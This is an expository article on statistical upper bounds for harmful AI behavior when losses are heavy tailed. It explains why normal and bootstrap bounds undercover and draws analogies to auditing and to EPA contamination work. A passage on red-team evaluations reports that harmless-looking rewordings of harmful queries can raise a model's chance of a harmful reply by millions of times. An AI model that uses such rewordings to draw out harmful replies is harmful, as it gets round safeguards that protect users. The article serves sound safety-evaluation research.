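# Confidence bounds on harmful AI behavior when losses are heavy tailed

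## Harm rates, harm severity and heavy tails

Before an AI system goes into use, its developers or outside evaluators usually run it on a set of test episodes and record the harm it does. An episode can be one prompt and one reply, or a long task in which the system browses the web, writes code and spends money. A test has a few hundred or a few thousand episodes, far fewer than users will generate, so the measured harm is only an estimate of future harm and may be too low by chance. Evaluators can allow for this by reporting an upper confidence bound, which they compute from the test results using a method that gives a value at or above the true level of harm at least 95 percent of the time.

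How hard it is to bound harm depends on how the harm is measured. The *harmful behavior rate* is the probability that an episode contains a specified harmful behavior, such as a coding agent deleting a user's files without permission. It is the mean of a variable that is 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if it does not. The *mean loss* μ also depends on how bad the harm is. Evaluators give each episode a *loss* X, a nonnegative severity score that is zero when no harm occurs, and μ is the expected value of X. Suppose that one agent wastes $1 of its user's money in one episode out of 100, and another wastes $1,000 equally often. Both have a harmful behavior rate of 1 percent, but their mean losses are one cent and $10.

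The mean loss per episode, μ, equals the harmful behavior rate times the average loss in episodes where harm occurs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) splits that average into the severity of a harmful action and its "blast radius" (how much the action can reach), by analogy with how banks break down expected credit losses. Multiplying the three factors only approximates μ, because the actions with the widest reach may also be the most severe.

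A loss is *heavy tailed* when rare extreme values contribute much of its mean or variance. The mean of a 0-or-1 variable is much easier to bound because the variable has no extreme values.

### An exact bound for a rate

Suppose that evaluators run n episodes and find harmful behavior in k of them. Suppose also that they sample independently: every episode comes from the same distribution, and the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. Then the count k has a binomial distribution, and the true rate p alone fixes every detail of that distribution. The method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 relies on this. For each candidate value of p, it takes the probability of seeing k or fewer harmful episodes. If that probability is very small, the candidate is too high to fit the data. The upper bound $p_U$ is the value at which the probability has fallen to exactly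 δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\delta .$$

Here δ is the permitted probability that the bound is too low, and it is 0.05 unless stated otherwise. In a worked example from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, four items in a sample of 20 are defective. Solving the equation by computer gives an upper limit of 0.401, about twice the observed proportion of 0.2. NIST presents this limit as the top of a two-sided 90 percent interval with a 5 percent error probability at each end, so on its own it is a one-sided 95 percent bound. A one-sided bound suits a safety test meant to avoid understating harm, because the only error that matters is a true rate above the bound.

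The *coverage* of a bound is the actual probability, over repetitions of the whole test, that the bound is at least the true value. The Clopper-Pearson bound never has coverage below 1 − δ, for any p and n. Its coverage is often somewhat higher, because k is a whole number and the coverage therefore cannot always equal 1 − δ exactly. A bound with coverage below 1 − δ has *undercoverage*. Coverage is a property of the procedure rather than of a single result, since the bound from any one test is either at least the true value or below it.

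When a test turns up no harm at all, the sum has a single term, $(1-p_U)^n=\delta$, so

$$p_U = 1-\delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses ln 20 ≈ 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without a complication. ASTM, an engineering standards body, has a standard practice for inspections that find no defects. AI testers now use the method too. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe the usual way to certify a language model. The tester defines a distribution of prompts, draws independent prompts from it, counts the replies that show the desired behavior, and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval.

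Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what such counts can establish for eight published test suites, most of them collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. No harmful replies to AdvBench's 520 prompts would give an upper bound of 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, on the rate of harmful replies. The largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, would give a bound of 0.14 percent. Kaur also calculated how often a system with a known rate would complete a suite without a harmful reply. A system with a true rate of 0.001 would do so on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73.1 percent of the time.

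The bound is still correct, because zero harmful replies in 313 gives an upper limit of about 0.95 percent, well above the true rate of 0.1 percent. Reading the clean result as a sign that the behavior is absent would be a mistake. Bringing the chance of a clean result below 5 percent takes 299 prompts at a true rate of 1 percent, about 3,000 at 0.1 percent and about 30,000 at 0.01 percent. Kaur assumed these rates rather than measuring them, so the audit assesses the sizes of the suites and does not rank the models tested with them.

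The formula assumes independent outcomes, which are hard to obtain in practice. Test suites often contain many prompts written from one template, and a system that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. For clusters of m prompts with correlation ρ between outcomes in a cluster, the standard correction divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur advises against using that reduced number in the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modeling the clustering directly.

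The harm rate also depends on the unit being counted. Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts led Claude 2 to give a reply more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives a two-sided 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the rate per prompt. The company had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 replies, but did not publish how many were harmful. The rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience, therefore cannot be calculated from the report. For agents, the rate per episode depends on the episode's length. If each step carries an independent probability h of a harmful action, an episode of T steps contains at least one with probability $1-(1-h)^T$. A probability of 0.0001 per step becomes a rate of about 1 percent for episodes of 100 steps.

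Finally, any bound applies only to the distribution from which the test episodes were drawn. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which a kind of prompt hardly ever occurs in the test but makes up nearly all of deployment. A test that finds no harm then gives no upper bound on harm in deployment.

### What heavy tailed means

The Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply to losses, because the mean of a loss does not determine the rest of its distribution. For example, two losses can both have a mean of 0.1 but very different largest values.

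The usual measure of spread is the variance, σ² = E[(X − μ)²], the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root σ is the standard deviation. The variance of a 0-or-1 variable is p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4, but the variance of a loss can be any size. Because the distances are squared, rare large values influence the variance even more than they influence the mean.

In the strict sense used by probability textbooks, a distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential: for every s > 0, the product $e^{sx}P(X>x)$ has no upper limit as x grows. The standard example is the Pareto distribution,

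$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{x_m}{x}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad x\ge x_m,$$

where $x_m$ is the smallest possible value and α is the *tail index*. Doubling x divides the probability by $2^\alpha$ however large x already is, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α above 2, both the mean and the variance are finite. With α above 1 and up to 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. At 1 or below, the mean itself is infinite, and the average of a growing sample never settles.

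When α is above 1, the top fraction P of values makes up a share $P^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$ of the total. The top 1 percent makes up about 5 percent of the total when α is 3, about 22 percent when it is 1.5, and about 66 percent when it is 1.1.

Strictly speaking, whether a distribution has a heavy tail depends on its behavior as losses go to infinity, which no finite test can observe. Most real losses have some maximum. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) point out in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that a firm cannot lose more than its capitalization and that no war can kill more people than are alive. A loss with a maximum has a finite mean and variance. But if the maximum lies far above anything in the data, the observations look just like draws from a distribution without one. An analyst who fits a Pareto tail to them may then find α below 1 and conclude that the mean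 is infinite.

The sample average can be far too low even when the mean is known to be finite. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) compares average war casualties in the historical record with a "shadow mean", an estimate that includes the part of the tail between the worst recorded war and the maximum possible casualties. In one set of estimates, the shadow mean is almost three times the sample mean at the lower casualty thresholds. In another, the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 7.5. These ratios depend on the fitted tail, so they are better evidence that the sample mean is too low than of how far off it is.

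For a safety test, it is useful to treat a loss as heavy tailed if rare extremes make up much of its mean or variance at the sample sizes evaluators can collect. Even a loss with a fixed maximum can meet this definition.

### Severity in money, tokens and damage

Heavy tails affect a safety evaluation most directly through the severity of harm. Good measurements of the harm AI agents do are scarce, but data on what they cost to run is available. *TraceLab* (2026) priced 4,265 sessions with the coding agents Claude and Codex at the providers' published rates. The mean cost was $9.70 per session and the median was $0.61, but one session in 100 cost $178 or more, so the most expensive 1 percent of sessions accounted for at least 18 percent of the total. Most of that money presumably bought useful work, so a safety test would not count it as a loss. The data does show how cost per session can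 be distributed when an agent decides how long to continue.

Token use can be even more concentrated when runs fail. *When Agents Fail* (2026) measured how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) agents used on benchmark tasks. When a Qwen model attempted a set of software-engineering tasks with the Pi harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, the 5 percent of runs with the highest token use consumed about 83 percent of all tokens, and failed attempts accounted for almost all token use. If an evaluator counted wasted computation as the loss, a few runs would account for most of the mean. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) ran eight models four times on each coding problem and found that the problems with the highest average cost also varied most from run to run. With the same number of runs per problem, estimates of average cost are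 therefore least precise for the problems that contribute most to the total.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the far tail of reply length with a method that targets longer and longer replies while keeping track of their probability. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, about one prompt in 10 drew a reply of more than 878 tokens, one in 100 more than 1,719, and one in 1,000 more than 8,118. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.000335. Between 1,719 and 20,000 tokens, these probabilities fall about as fast as a Pareto tail with α between 1.2 and 1.5, which would make the variance infinite. The actual variance is finite because providers cap the length of a reply. Four points from one run are weak evidence for any value of α, and the researchers used synthetic prompts that they generated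 from another model's vocabulary. They caution that the probabilities are not estimates of what happens in deployment.

Evidence on damage to people and property is coarser. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) applied the kind of inequality measures economists use for incomes to a repository of AI incidents from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Harms to the environment, infrastructure, property, physical safety and democracy were the most concentrated. Severity in such data is typically a ranking, not an amount, so the result cannot be converted into a tail index or a mean in dollars.

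*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, finds signs that incidents per unit of usage are falling while the largest losses per incident are rising. It warns that if little is done about the extreme risks, losses from AI agents could become heavy tailed, with rare severe events dominating the expected loss. This is a forecast about a market with little claims history, but if it is right, the mean loss could rise even as the rate of harmful behavior falls.

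### Risk that differs between prompts

Even when a test records only yes or no, heavy tails can arise because the probability of harm may vary enormously between prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of the 313 StrongREJECT queries from each of five models, without using jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 percent of the queries, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. The probability of harm was therefore low but above zero for many queries.

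The researchers next had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and without attempting an attack. The probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. The table shows one query, about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, with the most harmful of its 25 rewordings for each model.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
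|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

For Llama the ratio is about two million. The smallest of these numbers deserve some caution, since 10,000 direct samples cannot confirm a probability near one in ten million, and the right-hand column shows the highest of 25 estimates. The high values have better support, because harmful replies turned up sooner when Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the rewordings they had estimated to be riskiest.

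In a hypothetical case based on the Llama figures, one wording in 1,000 has a harm probability of 0.28 and each of the others has a probability of 0.00000013. The harmful behavior rate over all wordings is about 0.00028, nearly all of it due to the risky wordings. A test of 313 randomly chosen wordings has a 73 percent chance (0.999³¹³) of missing every risky one, even if the evaluators collect 10,000 replies to each wording. If they do, and none of the 3.13 million replies is harmful, treating the replies as independent trials and applying the rule of three would give an upper limit of about one in a million. The true rate is nearly 300 times higher.

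The remedy is to draw a fresh prompt for every reply, or to count prompts as the trials. With one reply per independently drawn prompt, each outcome is an independent 0 or 1, so the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid again, however unevenly the risk is spread. With 313 prompts, however, the bound can be no tighter than about 1 percent. Evaluators can instead estimate a probability of harm for each prompt and average the estimates. Because a few rare prompts account for most of the mean, these probabilities behave like a heavy-tailed variable, even though none can exceed 1.

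### Weights that correct for oversampling

Heavy tails can also come from the design of the test. To see rare harms more often, evaluators can sample from an altered, less safe version of the system and then correct for the change. If the deployed system produces an output x with probability p(x) and the altered version with probability q(x), each harmful output counts in the average with the *importance weight*

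$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The weights make the average right in expectation, as long as the altered version can produce every harmful output the deployed system can. They also turn a 0-or-1 outcome into a number with no obvious maximum. Most harmful outputs get a weight below 1, because the altered version produces them more often. But a harmful output that the deployed system produces once in 10,000 replies and the altered version once in 10 million gets a weight of 1,000. It adds 0.0001 to the true rate, and a test of ordinary size will almost certainly not include it.

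### A running example

A simple invented loss distribution with the same features allows exact calculation. In each episode the loss is 0 with probability 0.99, 1 with probability 0.0099, and 1,000 with probability 0.0001. If one unit is $100 of damage, an ordinary mishap costs $100 and the rare disaster costs $100,000. Evaluators test the system on 10,000 independent episodes.

| Loss | Probability | Expected number in 10,000 episodes | Contribution to the mean | Share of the mean |
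|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 9,900 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 99 | 0.0099 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |

The mean loss is μ = 0.0099 + 0.1 = 0.1099. The average squared loss is 0.0099 × 1² + 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100.0099. Subtracting μ² leaves a variance of about 99.998 and a standard deviation of almost exactly 10, roughly 90 times the mean. The rarest outcome accounts for 91 percent of the mean and almost all of the variance. The distribution is clearly heavy tailed in the working sense, though not in the strict sense, because no loss exceeds 1,000.

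The harmful behavior rate in this example is 1 percent, and 10,000 episodes are ample for bounding it. If the test contains the expected 100 harmful episodes, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is about 1.18 percent. But if every harm were ordinary, the rate would be the same and the mean loss would be 0.01, an eleventh of its actual value.

Even the correct mean does not show how large a single loss can be. A system that can cause a loss of 1,000 can have a mean loss of 0.11 per episode, which sounds mild. For this reason, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates expected loss from "stressed" loss, which is the loss under a stated severe but plausible scenario. Calculating stressed loss does not require estimating the scenario's probability.

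Estimating the mean from the test is harder than bounding the rate, because the mean depends almost entirely on an outcome that occurs on average once in 10,000 episodes. The probability that it never occurs in the test is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and in that case an upper limit from the normal approximation falls far below the true mean of 0.1099.

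## How the normal approximation understates risk

The usual upper bound for a mean comes from the central limit theorem. If independent losses have a finite variance, the distribution of their average approaches a normal curve as the number of episodes n grows. The curve is centered on μ and has standard deviation σ/√n. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its center only 5 percent of the time, so adding 1.645σ/√n to the sample mean should give a number at or above μ in about 95 percent of tests. Evaluators do not know σ and use the sample standard deviation s instead:

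$$U=\bar X+1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i-\bar X)^2 .$$

This *normal bound* is easy to compute and requires no assumption about the largest possible loss. But the central limit theorem only describes the limit as the sample size n grows, so it does not guarantee 95 percent coverage at any particular n. For heavy-tailed losses, the coverage can be far lower.

### When the rare loss is absent

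In the running example, 37 percent of 10,000-episode tests contain no loss of 1,000. These tests have about 99 losses of 1 and zeros everywhere else, so the sample mean is about 0.0099 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.099. The margin is 1.645 × 0.099/100 ≈ 0.0016, which gives a normal bound of 0.0115, about a tenth of the true mean of 0.1099.

The table gives the bound for other numbers of rare losses, assuming 99 ordinary ones each time.

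| Losses of 1,000 in the test | Probability | Sample mean | s | Normal bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.0115 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.1099 | 10.0 | 0.274 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.2099 | 14.1 | 0.443 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.3099 | 17.3 | 0.595 |

A single loss of 1,000 in the sample raises the bound above μ. The bound's coverage is therefore the probability of seeing at least one such loss, which is about 63 percent instead of 95 percent.

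The margin is meant to protect against an unlucky sample, but here it shrinks along with the mean. The missing event would have raised the sample mean from 0.01 to 0.11 and the sample standard deviation from 0.1 to 10. Without it, the true mean lies about 100 estimated standard errors above the sample mean. Under a normal curve, a gap that large is practically impossible, but here it occurs in more than a third of tests. If evaluators knew that σ was 10, the bound in the same unlucky test would be 0.0099 + 0.1645 ≈ 0.174, well above μ. At this sample size, the bound fails only because evaluators estimate the spread from the same losses as the mean.

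For any loss with a long right tail, samples with a low mean also tend to have a low variance, because the covariance between the sample mean and the sample variance is E[(X − μ)³]/n, which is positive for such losses. In the extreme case, a test with no harm has a mean and standard deviation of zero, so the normal bound is also zero, however many episodes the test had.

### Other sample sizes

With 1,000 episodes, a loss of 1,000 appears in only about one test in 10. In the other nine, the bound is near 0.015, well below the true mean of about 0.11. When the loss does appear, the bound is about 2.65, or 24 times the true mean. The bound is therefore above the true mean in only about 10 percent of tests.

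Increasing the test to 30,000 episodes raises coverage to only about 80 percent. The expected number of rare losses is then three, and the chance of seeing none is only 5 percent. A test with exactly one rare loss has a sample mean of about 0.043 and a margin of about 0.055, so its upper bound is 0.098, still below the true mean of 0.1099. The bound therefore fails in every test with no rare loss or just one, and these make up 20 percent of all tests.

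A simple approximation explains the pattern. If a test contains K losses of 1,000, they add 1,000K/n to the sample mean and about 1.645 × 1,000√K/n to the margin. The ordinary losses contribute about 0.0099 to the bound and the same to μ, so they nearly cancel. The bound reaches μ when

$$K+1.645\sqrt K\;\ge\;\lambda,$$

where λ = n/10,000 is the expected number of rare losses. One event gives 2.645 on the left, which is enough for 10,000 or 20,000 episodes but not for 30,000.

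| Episodes | Expected losses of 1,000 | Fewest that lift the bound to μ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 20,000 | 2 | 1 | 86% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 2 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| 200,000 | 20 | 14 | 93% |

Coverage drops between 20,000 and 30,000 episodes because the number of events needed rises from one to two. It is still slightly below 95 percent at 200,000 episodes, twenty times the original test.

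### Why a large sample is no defense

How quickly an average becomes normal depends on the *skewness* of the loss, γ = E[(X − μ)³]/σ³, which measures how lopsided the distribution is and is zero for a symmetric one. In the running example, γ is almost exactly 100. Averaging n losses divides the skewness by √n, so the mean of 10,000 episodes still has a skewness of 1.

The Berry-Esseen theorem turns this into a guarantee. For every n and every z,

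$$\left|P\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,(\bar X-\mu)}{\sigma}\le z\right)-\Phi(z)\right|\;\le\;\frac{C\,E|X-\mu|^3}{\sigma^3\sqrt n}.$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and C is a constant below one half that works for every distribution. The right-hand side is about 50/√n in the running example. At 10,000 episodes that is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees only that the normal approximation is within 50 percentage points of the true probability. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point takes 25 million episodes.

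The theorem covers the worst case, and the real error is usually smaller. It also treats σ as known, which hides the problem of a low s. A standard refinement handles both points: for large n, the probability that the normal bound is too low is roughly

$$0.05+0.11\,\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt n}.$$

For 200,000 episodes, this gives 7.5 percent, while the exact figure is 6.6 percent. Getting within one percentage point of the intended 5 percent would take about 1.2 million episodes. The required n grows with the square of the skewness, so no single sample size is large enough for every loss distribution.

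Evaluators cannot rely on the skewness of their own data to detect when the approximation fails. When the test contains no loss of 1,000, the sample skewness is about 10 instead of 100. Putting 10 into the formula gives an error probability of about 6 percent, which looks harmless, but in these same tests the bound is a tenth of the true mean.

### Why the bootstrap cannot help

The *bootstrap* uses the observed data in place of the normal curve. An analyst draws n losses at random with replacement from the n observed losses, computes their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The upper bound is the 95th percentile of these means. The method can reproduce a skewed distribution and needs no formula for the standard error.

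However, the bootstrap can only reuse losses that the test contains. If none of 10,000 episodes had a loss of 1,000, every resample consists of zeros and ones, and the bootstrap bound is about 0.0116. If the test has one such loss, a resample may include it several times, and the bound is about 0.31. Coverage is again 63 percent. Increasing the number of resamples makes the computed bound more precise but doesn't improve its coverage, because resampling adds no new episodes.

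The bootstrap-t, a more refined version of the bootstrap, replaces the multiplier 1.645 with one that allows for skewness, calculated from the mean and standard deviation of each resample. This helps when the sample already shows the skewness. If the sample contains only zeros and ones, the new multiplier stays close to the old one.

### Simulations with known means

Simulations can measure coverage directly because the researcher chooses the distribution and knows its mean. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses upper bounds on expected loss to choose how many answers a predictor should return to keep its average loss below a limit. The paper tests the normal bound and several others at five sample sizes from 100 to 10,000, with one million simulated data sets for each setting. Its main results use δ = 0.1, which means a target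 coverage of 90 percent.

Bates and colleagues tested losses between 0 and 1, using Bernoulli (0-or-1) and beta distributions with means of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The normal bound's coverage was often below 90 percent, particularly when the mean was small, and recovered only in large samples. The paper left the normal bound out of its comparison of how tight the bounds were because it missed the target in most settings. The binomial distribution gives the size of the shortfall in the Bernoulli case. With a mean of 0.001 and 1,000 observations, 37 percent of samples contain only zeros and give a bound of zero, so coverage is 63 percent. At 10,000 observations it is 87 percent. None of these losses exceeds 1, so the normal bound can fail when losses are rare, even if they are not severe.

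For losses with no maximum, the researchers used three families of distributions: the gamma, the log-normal (the exponential of a normal variable) and the squared t (the square of a variable with Student's t distribution). They scaled each distribution to a mean of 1 and used a light-tailed and a heavy-tailed version of each family. Coverage was close to 90 percent in the light-tailed versions and far lower in the heavy-tailed ones. The heavy-tailed log-normal, whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, has a skewness of about 414. The heavy-tailed squared t has a tail index of 2 and therefore infinite variance, so the usual central limit theorem does not apply to it.

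In simulations with unbounded losses, Bates and colleagues found that the normal bound was much closer to the true mean than the alternative bound they tried, which had valid coverage. They recommend the normal bound when the losses are believed to be light tailed and the sample is moderately large. This advice is reasonable for someone with grounds for that belief, such as knowledge of how the losses arise. A sample without extreme values doesn't justify the belief, because heavy-tailed losses often produce such samples too.

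Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, studied the more ordinary problem of error bars on language models' scores on small benchmarks. In their basic experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, two-sided 95 percent normal intervals covered the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples also fell short of 95 percent. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some normal intervals extended below 0 or above 100 percent, and others shrank to a single point because a model's results were all the same.

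The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over accuracies from 0 to 1, and it can be much larger near zero, where harmful behavior rates usually are. At a true rate of 1 percent, no harm occurs in 37 percent of tests with 100 episodes, and the interval then runs from zero to zero. That interval excludes the true rate, so coverage cannot exceed 63 percent.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, an older approximation for proportions, or Bayesian intervals. They consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval too wide. Correct coverage on average may be good enough for comparing benchmark scores, but it is less attractive for a safety limit, where the guarantee should hold whatever the true rate is. The basic experiment also favored the Bayesian method, because the accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When the researchers changed the distribution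 of accuracies, Bayesian coverage was generally still no worse than that of the normal interval.

They accept normal intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions, though they decline to name a sample size that is always enough. This advice suits right-or-wrong scores that are not too close to 0 or 100 percent. It does not carry over to severity scores, since coverage in the running example is 63 percent even with 10,000 episodes.

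### Rare errors in financial audits

Accountants ran into this problem more than half a century ago. An auditor checks a sample of a company's accounts to find an upper limit on the total error in its books. Most accounts are correct and a few contain errors, some large. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey from the National Academies Press, cites data on 55 sets of customer accounts, in which the median error rate was 2.4 percent. The sets came from audits with unusually many errors, so typical rates were probably lower.

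In 1963 Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells told the American Statistical Association that the standard formulas did not work because, when a sample has no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the auditor has no basis for a limit. In *Behavior of major statistical estimators in sampling accounting populations* (1975), Neter and Loebbecke measured the formulas' failures more broadly. They built test populations from four real sets of accounts, varied the share of accounts with errors, and drew 600 samples of 100 accounts from each population.

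*Statistical Methods in Auditing* (Swinamer, 1996) reproduces coverage figures for four populations of accounts. One common method multiplies the average error in the sample by the number of accounts and adds a normal margin. Its nominal coverage was 95.4 percent, but actual coverage across the four populations was 21 to 31 percent when 0.5 percent of accounts contained errors, and 30 to 42 percent when 1 percent did. Giving larger accounts a higher chance of selection, which auditors often prefer, reduced coverage to 5.2 percent in one population. Even when 30 percent of accounts had errors, coverage was 75 percent in the population with the largest overstatements.

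In the two populations where every error was an overstatement, all the misses at low error rates were on the dangerous side, with the true error above the upper limit. To explain this, Swinamer quotes the auditing researchers Anderson and Teitlebaum, who wrote that to treat the variability of two or three small errors as typical is "precisely to assume that there are no large errors in the population", which is what the audit was meant to establish.

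Frost and Tamura later varied the sample size, using errors with an exponential distribution, which has a light tail. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reprints their results. The table below gives the probability that the true error exceeded the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent normal interval. This probability would be 2.5 percent if the normal approximation were accurate.

| Accounts sampled | 1% have errors | 2% have errors | 4% have errors | 16% have errors |
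|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65.0% | 48.3% | 32.4% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 48.5% | 32.9% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 200 | 32.7% | 21.5% | 14.2% | 7.2% |
| 800 | 14.4% | 9.9% | 7.0% | 4.5% |

The failure rate is nearly the same for 50 accounts at an error rate of 4 percent, 100 at 2 percent and 200 at 1 percent, because each sample contains two errors on average. The expected number of errors largely determines the failure rate, just as the expected number of rare losses determines coverage in the running example. An evaluator should therefore judge the size of a safety test by how many severe episodes it is likely to contain, and by that measure 10,000 episodes can be a very small sample.

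Some later methods keep the normal framework and correct it. Helmers (1998), in *Inference on rare errors using asymptotic expansions and bootstrap calibration*, adjusts the upper limit for skewness and then uses the bootstrap to tune its coverage, but both steps still depend on the errors in the sample. Stringer, working with the statistician Frederick Stephan, instead developed a limit that stays above zero even when the auditor finds no errors. It relies on an assumption from outside the sample, that an account's recorded value can overstate its true value by at most the full recorded amount.

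### Skewed contamination data

The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a 95 percent upper limit on the mean concentration of a pollutant to decide whether a site needs cleanup. Like heavy-tailed losses, pollutant readings in soil are often low in most places and very high in a few. If the limit is too low, the agency may declare a contaminated site clean.

Singh, Singh and Iaci (2002), in *Estimation of the Exposure Point Concentration Term Using a Gamma Distribution*, tested for the EPA several methods of bounding a mean, using simulated gamma data with sample sizes from 5 to 100 and 15,000 data sets per setting. Limits from Student's t, which replace 1.645 with a somewhat larger multiplier for small samples, did not achieve 95 percent coverage, and neither did the ordinary bootstrap. The bootstrap-t covered the mean about 90 percent of the time, and closer to 95 percent in larger samples.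 Two formulas that correct for skewness also fell short, except when the skewness was mild. For highly skewed data, Singh and colleagues rejected the common rule that 30 observations are enough for the central limit theorem. Their most skewed distribution had a skewness of only about 6, compared with 100 in the running example.

In a more extreme worked example, they drew 20 values from a log-normal distribution with a true mean of 13,360, and the sample mean was 1,284. They then computed limits in several ways.

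| Method | 95 percent upper limit |
|---|---|
| Student's t | 2,518 |
| Adjusted gamma | 3,278 |
| Chebyshev inequality with estimated s | 4,395 |
| Bootstrap-t | 5,823 |
| Log-normal formula | 87,052 |

Only the formula that assumes the correct family of distributions gives a limit above the true mean, and that limit is more than six times too high. The data also passed a test for a gamma distribution, under which the estimated mean was 1,278. Singh and colleagues preferred the gamma limit of 3,278, about a quarter of the true mean, because they considered log-normal means and limits unrealistically large for real sites. They may be right about real sites, but that is a judgment about contamination that cannot be settled from the 20 numbers alone.

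The disagreement continues over EPA's current software. The agency's *ProUCL Software* page explains that earlier versions put coverage first and sometimes recommended gross overestimates of the mean, which can lead the agency to treat a clean site as contaminated. Version 5.2, released in 2022, gives more weight to how close the limit is to the true mean and no longer recommends the Chebyshev limit. The Florida Department of Environmental Protection's *USEPA ProUCL Version 5.2 Review* objects to the loss of coverage. It cites simulations in which the recommended 95 percent limit covered the mean only 80 percent of the time for skewed data sets of 10 samples, and recommends staying with the previous version.

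Both sides have a point, since a limit that is nearly always far too high also leads to bad decisions. But users need to know that a limit with 80 percent coverage is too low four times as often as its 95 percent label implies. Version 5.2 recommends no limit for some data sets that are too small or too skewed. In those cases, the EPA advises users to check how the samples were collected, consider what they know about the site, and consult a statistician.

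## Why no upper limit is possible without an assumption about the tail

The normal bound and the bootstrap fail in the running example because both rely on the sample for information about rare losses. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves that no method can give a useful confidence interval for a mean, at any sample size, without some restriction on the distribution.

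Their theorem applies to any class of distributions in which every distribution has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution, and any mixture of two distributions also belongs to the class. Suppose an interval contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution in the class. Then, whichever of these distributions the data comes from, the interval also contains any other number with probability at least 1 − δ. The result holds even if the evaluators decide after each observation whether to continue, as long as they eventually stop.

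The second condition fails because losses, which are never negative, cannot have a negative mean. Bates and colleagues state a one-sided version that still holds. If a method's upper bound is at least the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every loss distribution with a finite mean, then the bound is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ.

### A rare loss that the test misses

In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove the 1956 theorem by mixing a tiny probability of a huge value into the true distribution. The same approach works for losses.

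Let F be the true distribution of the loss, with mean μ, and let M be any number above μ, however large. Define a second distribution G, which produces a loss from F with probability 1 − ε and a planted loss of exactly h with probability ε, where

$$h=\mu+\frac{M-\mu}{\epsilon}.$$

The mean of G is (1 − ε)μ + εh, which equals M. A test of n episodes from G contains no planted loss with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nε. If the test contains no planted loss, its results have the same distribution as results from F.

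Now let U be an upper bound that is valid for every loss distribution with a finite mean. Since G has mean M, U must be at least M with probability at least 1 − δ when the data comes from G. Switching from G to F changes this probability by at most nε, so

$$P_F(U\ge M)\;\ge\;1-\delta-n\epsilon .$$

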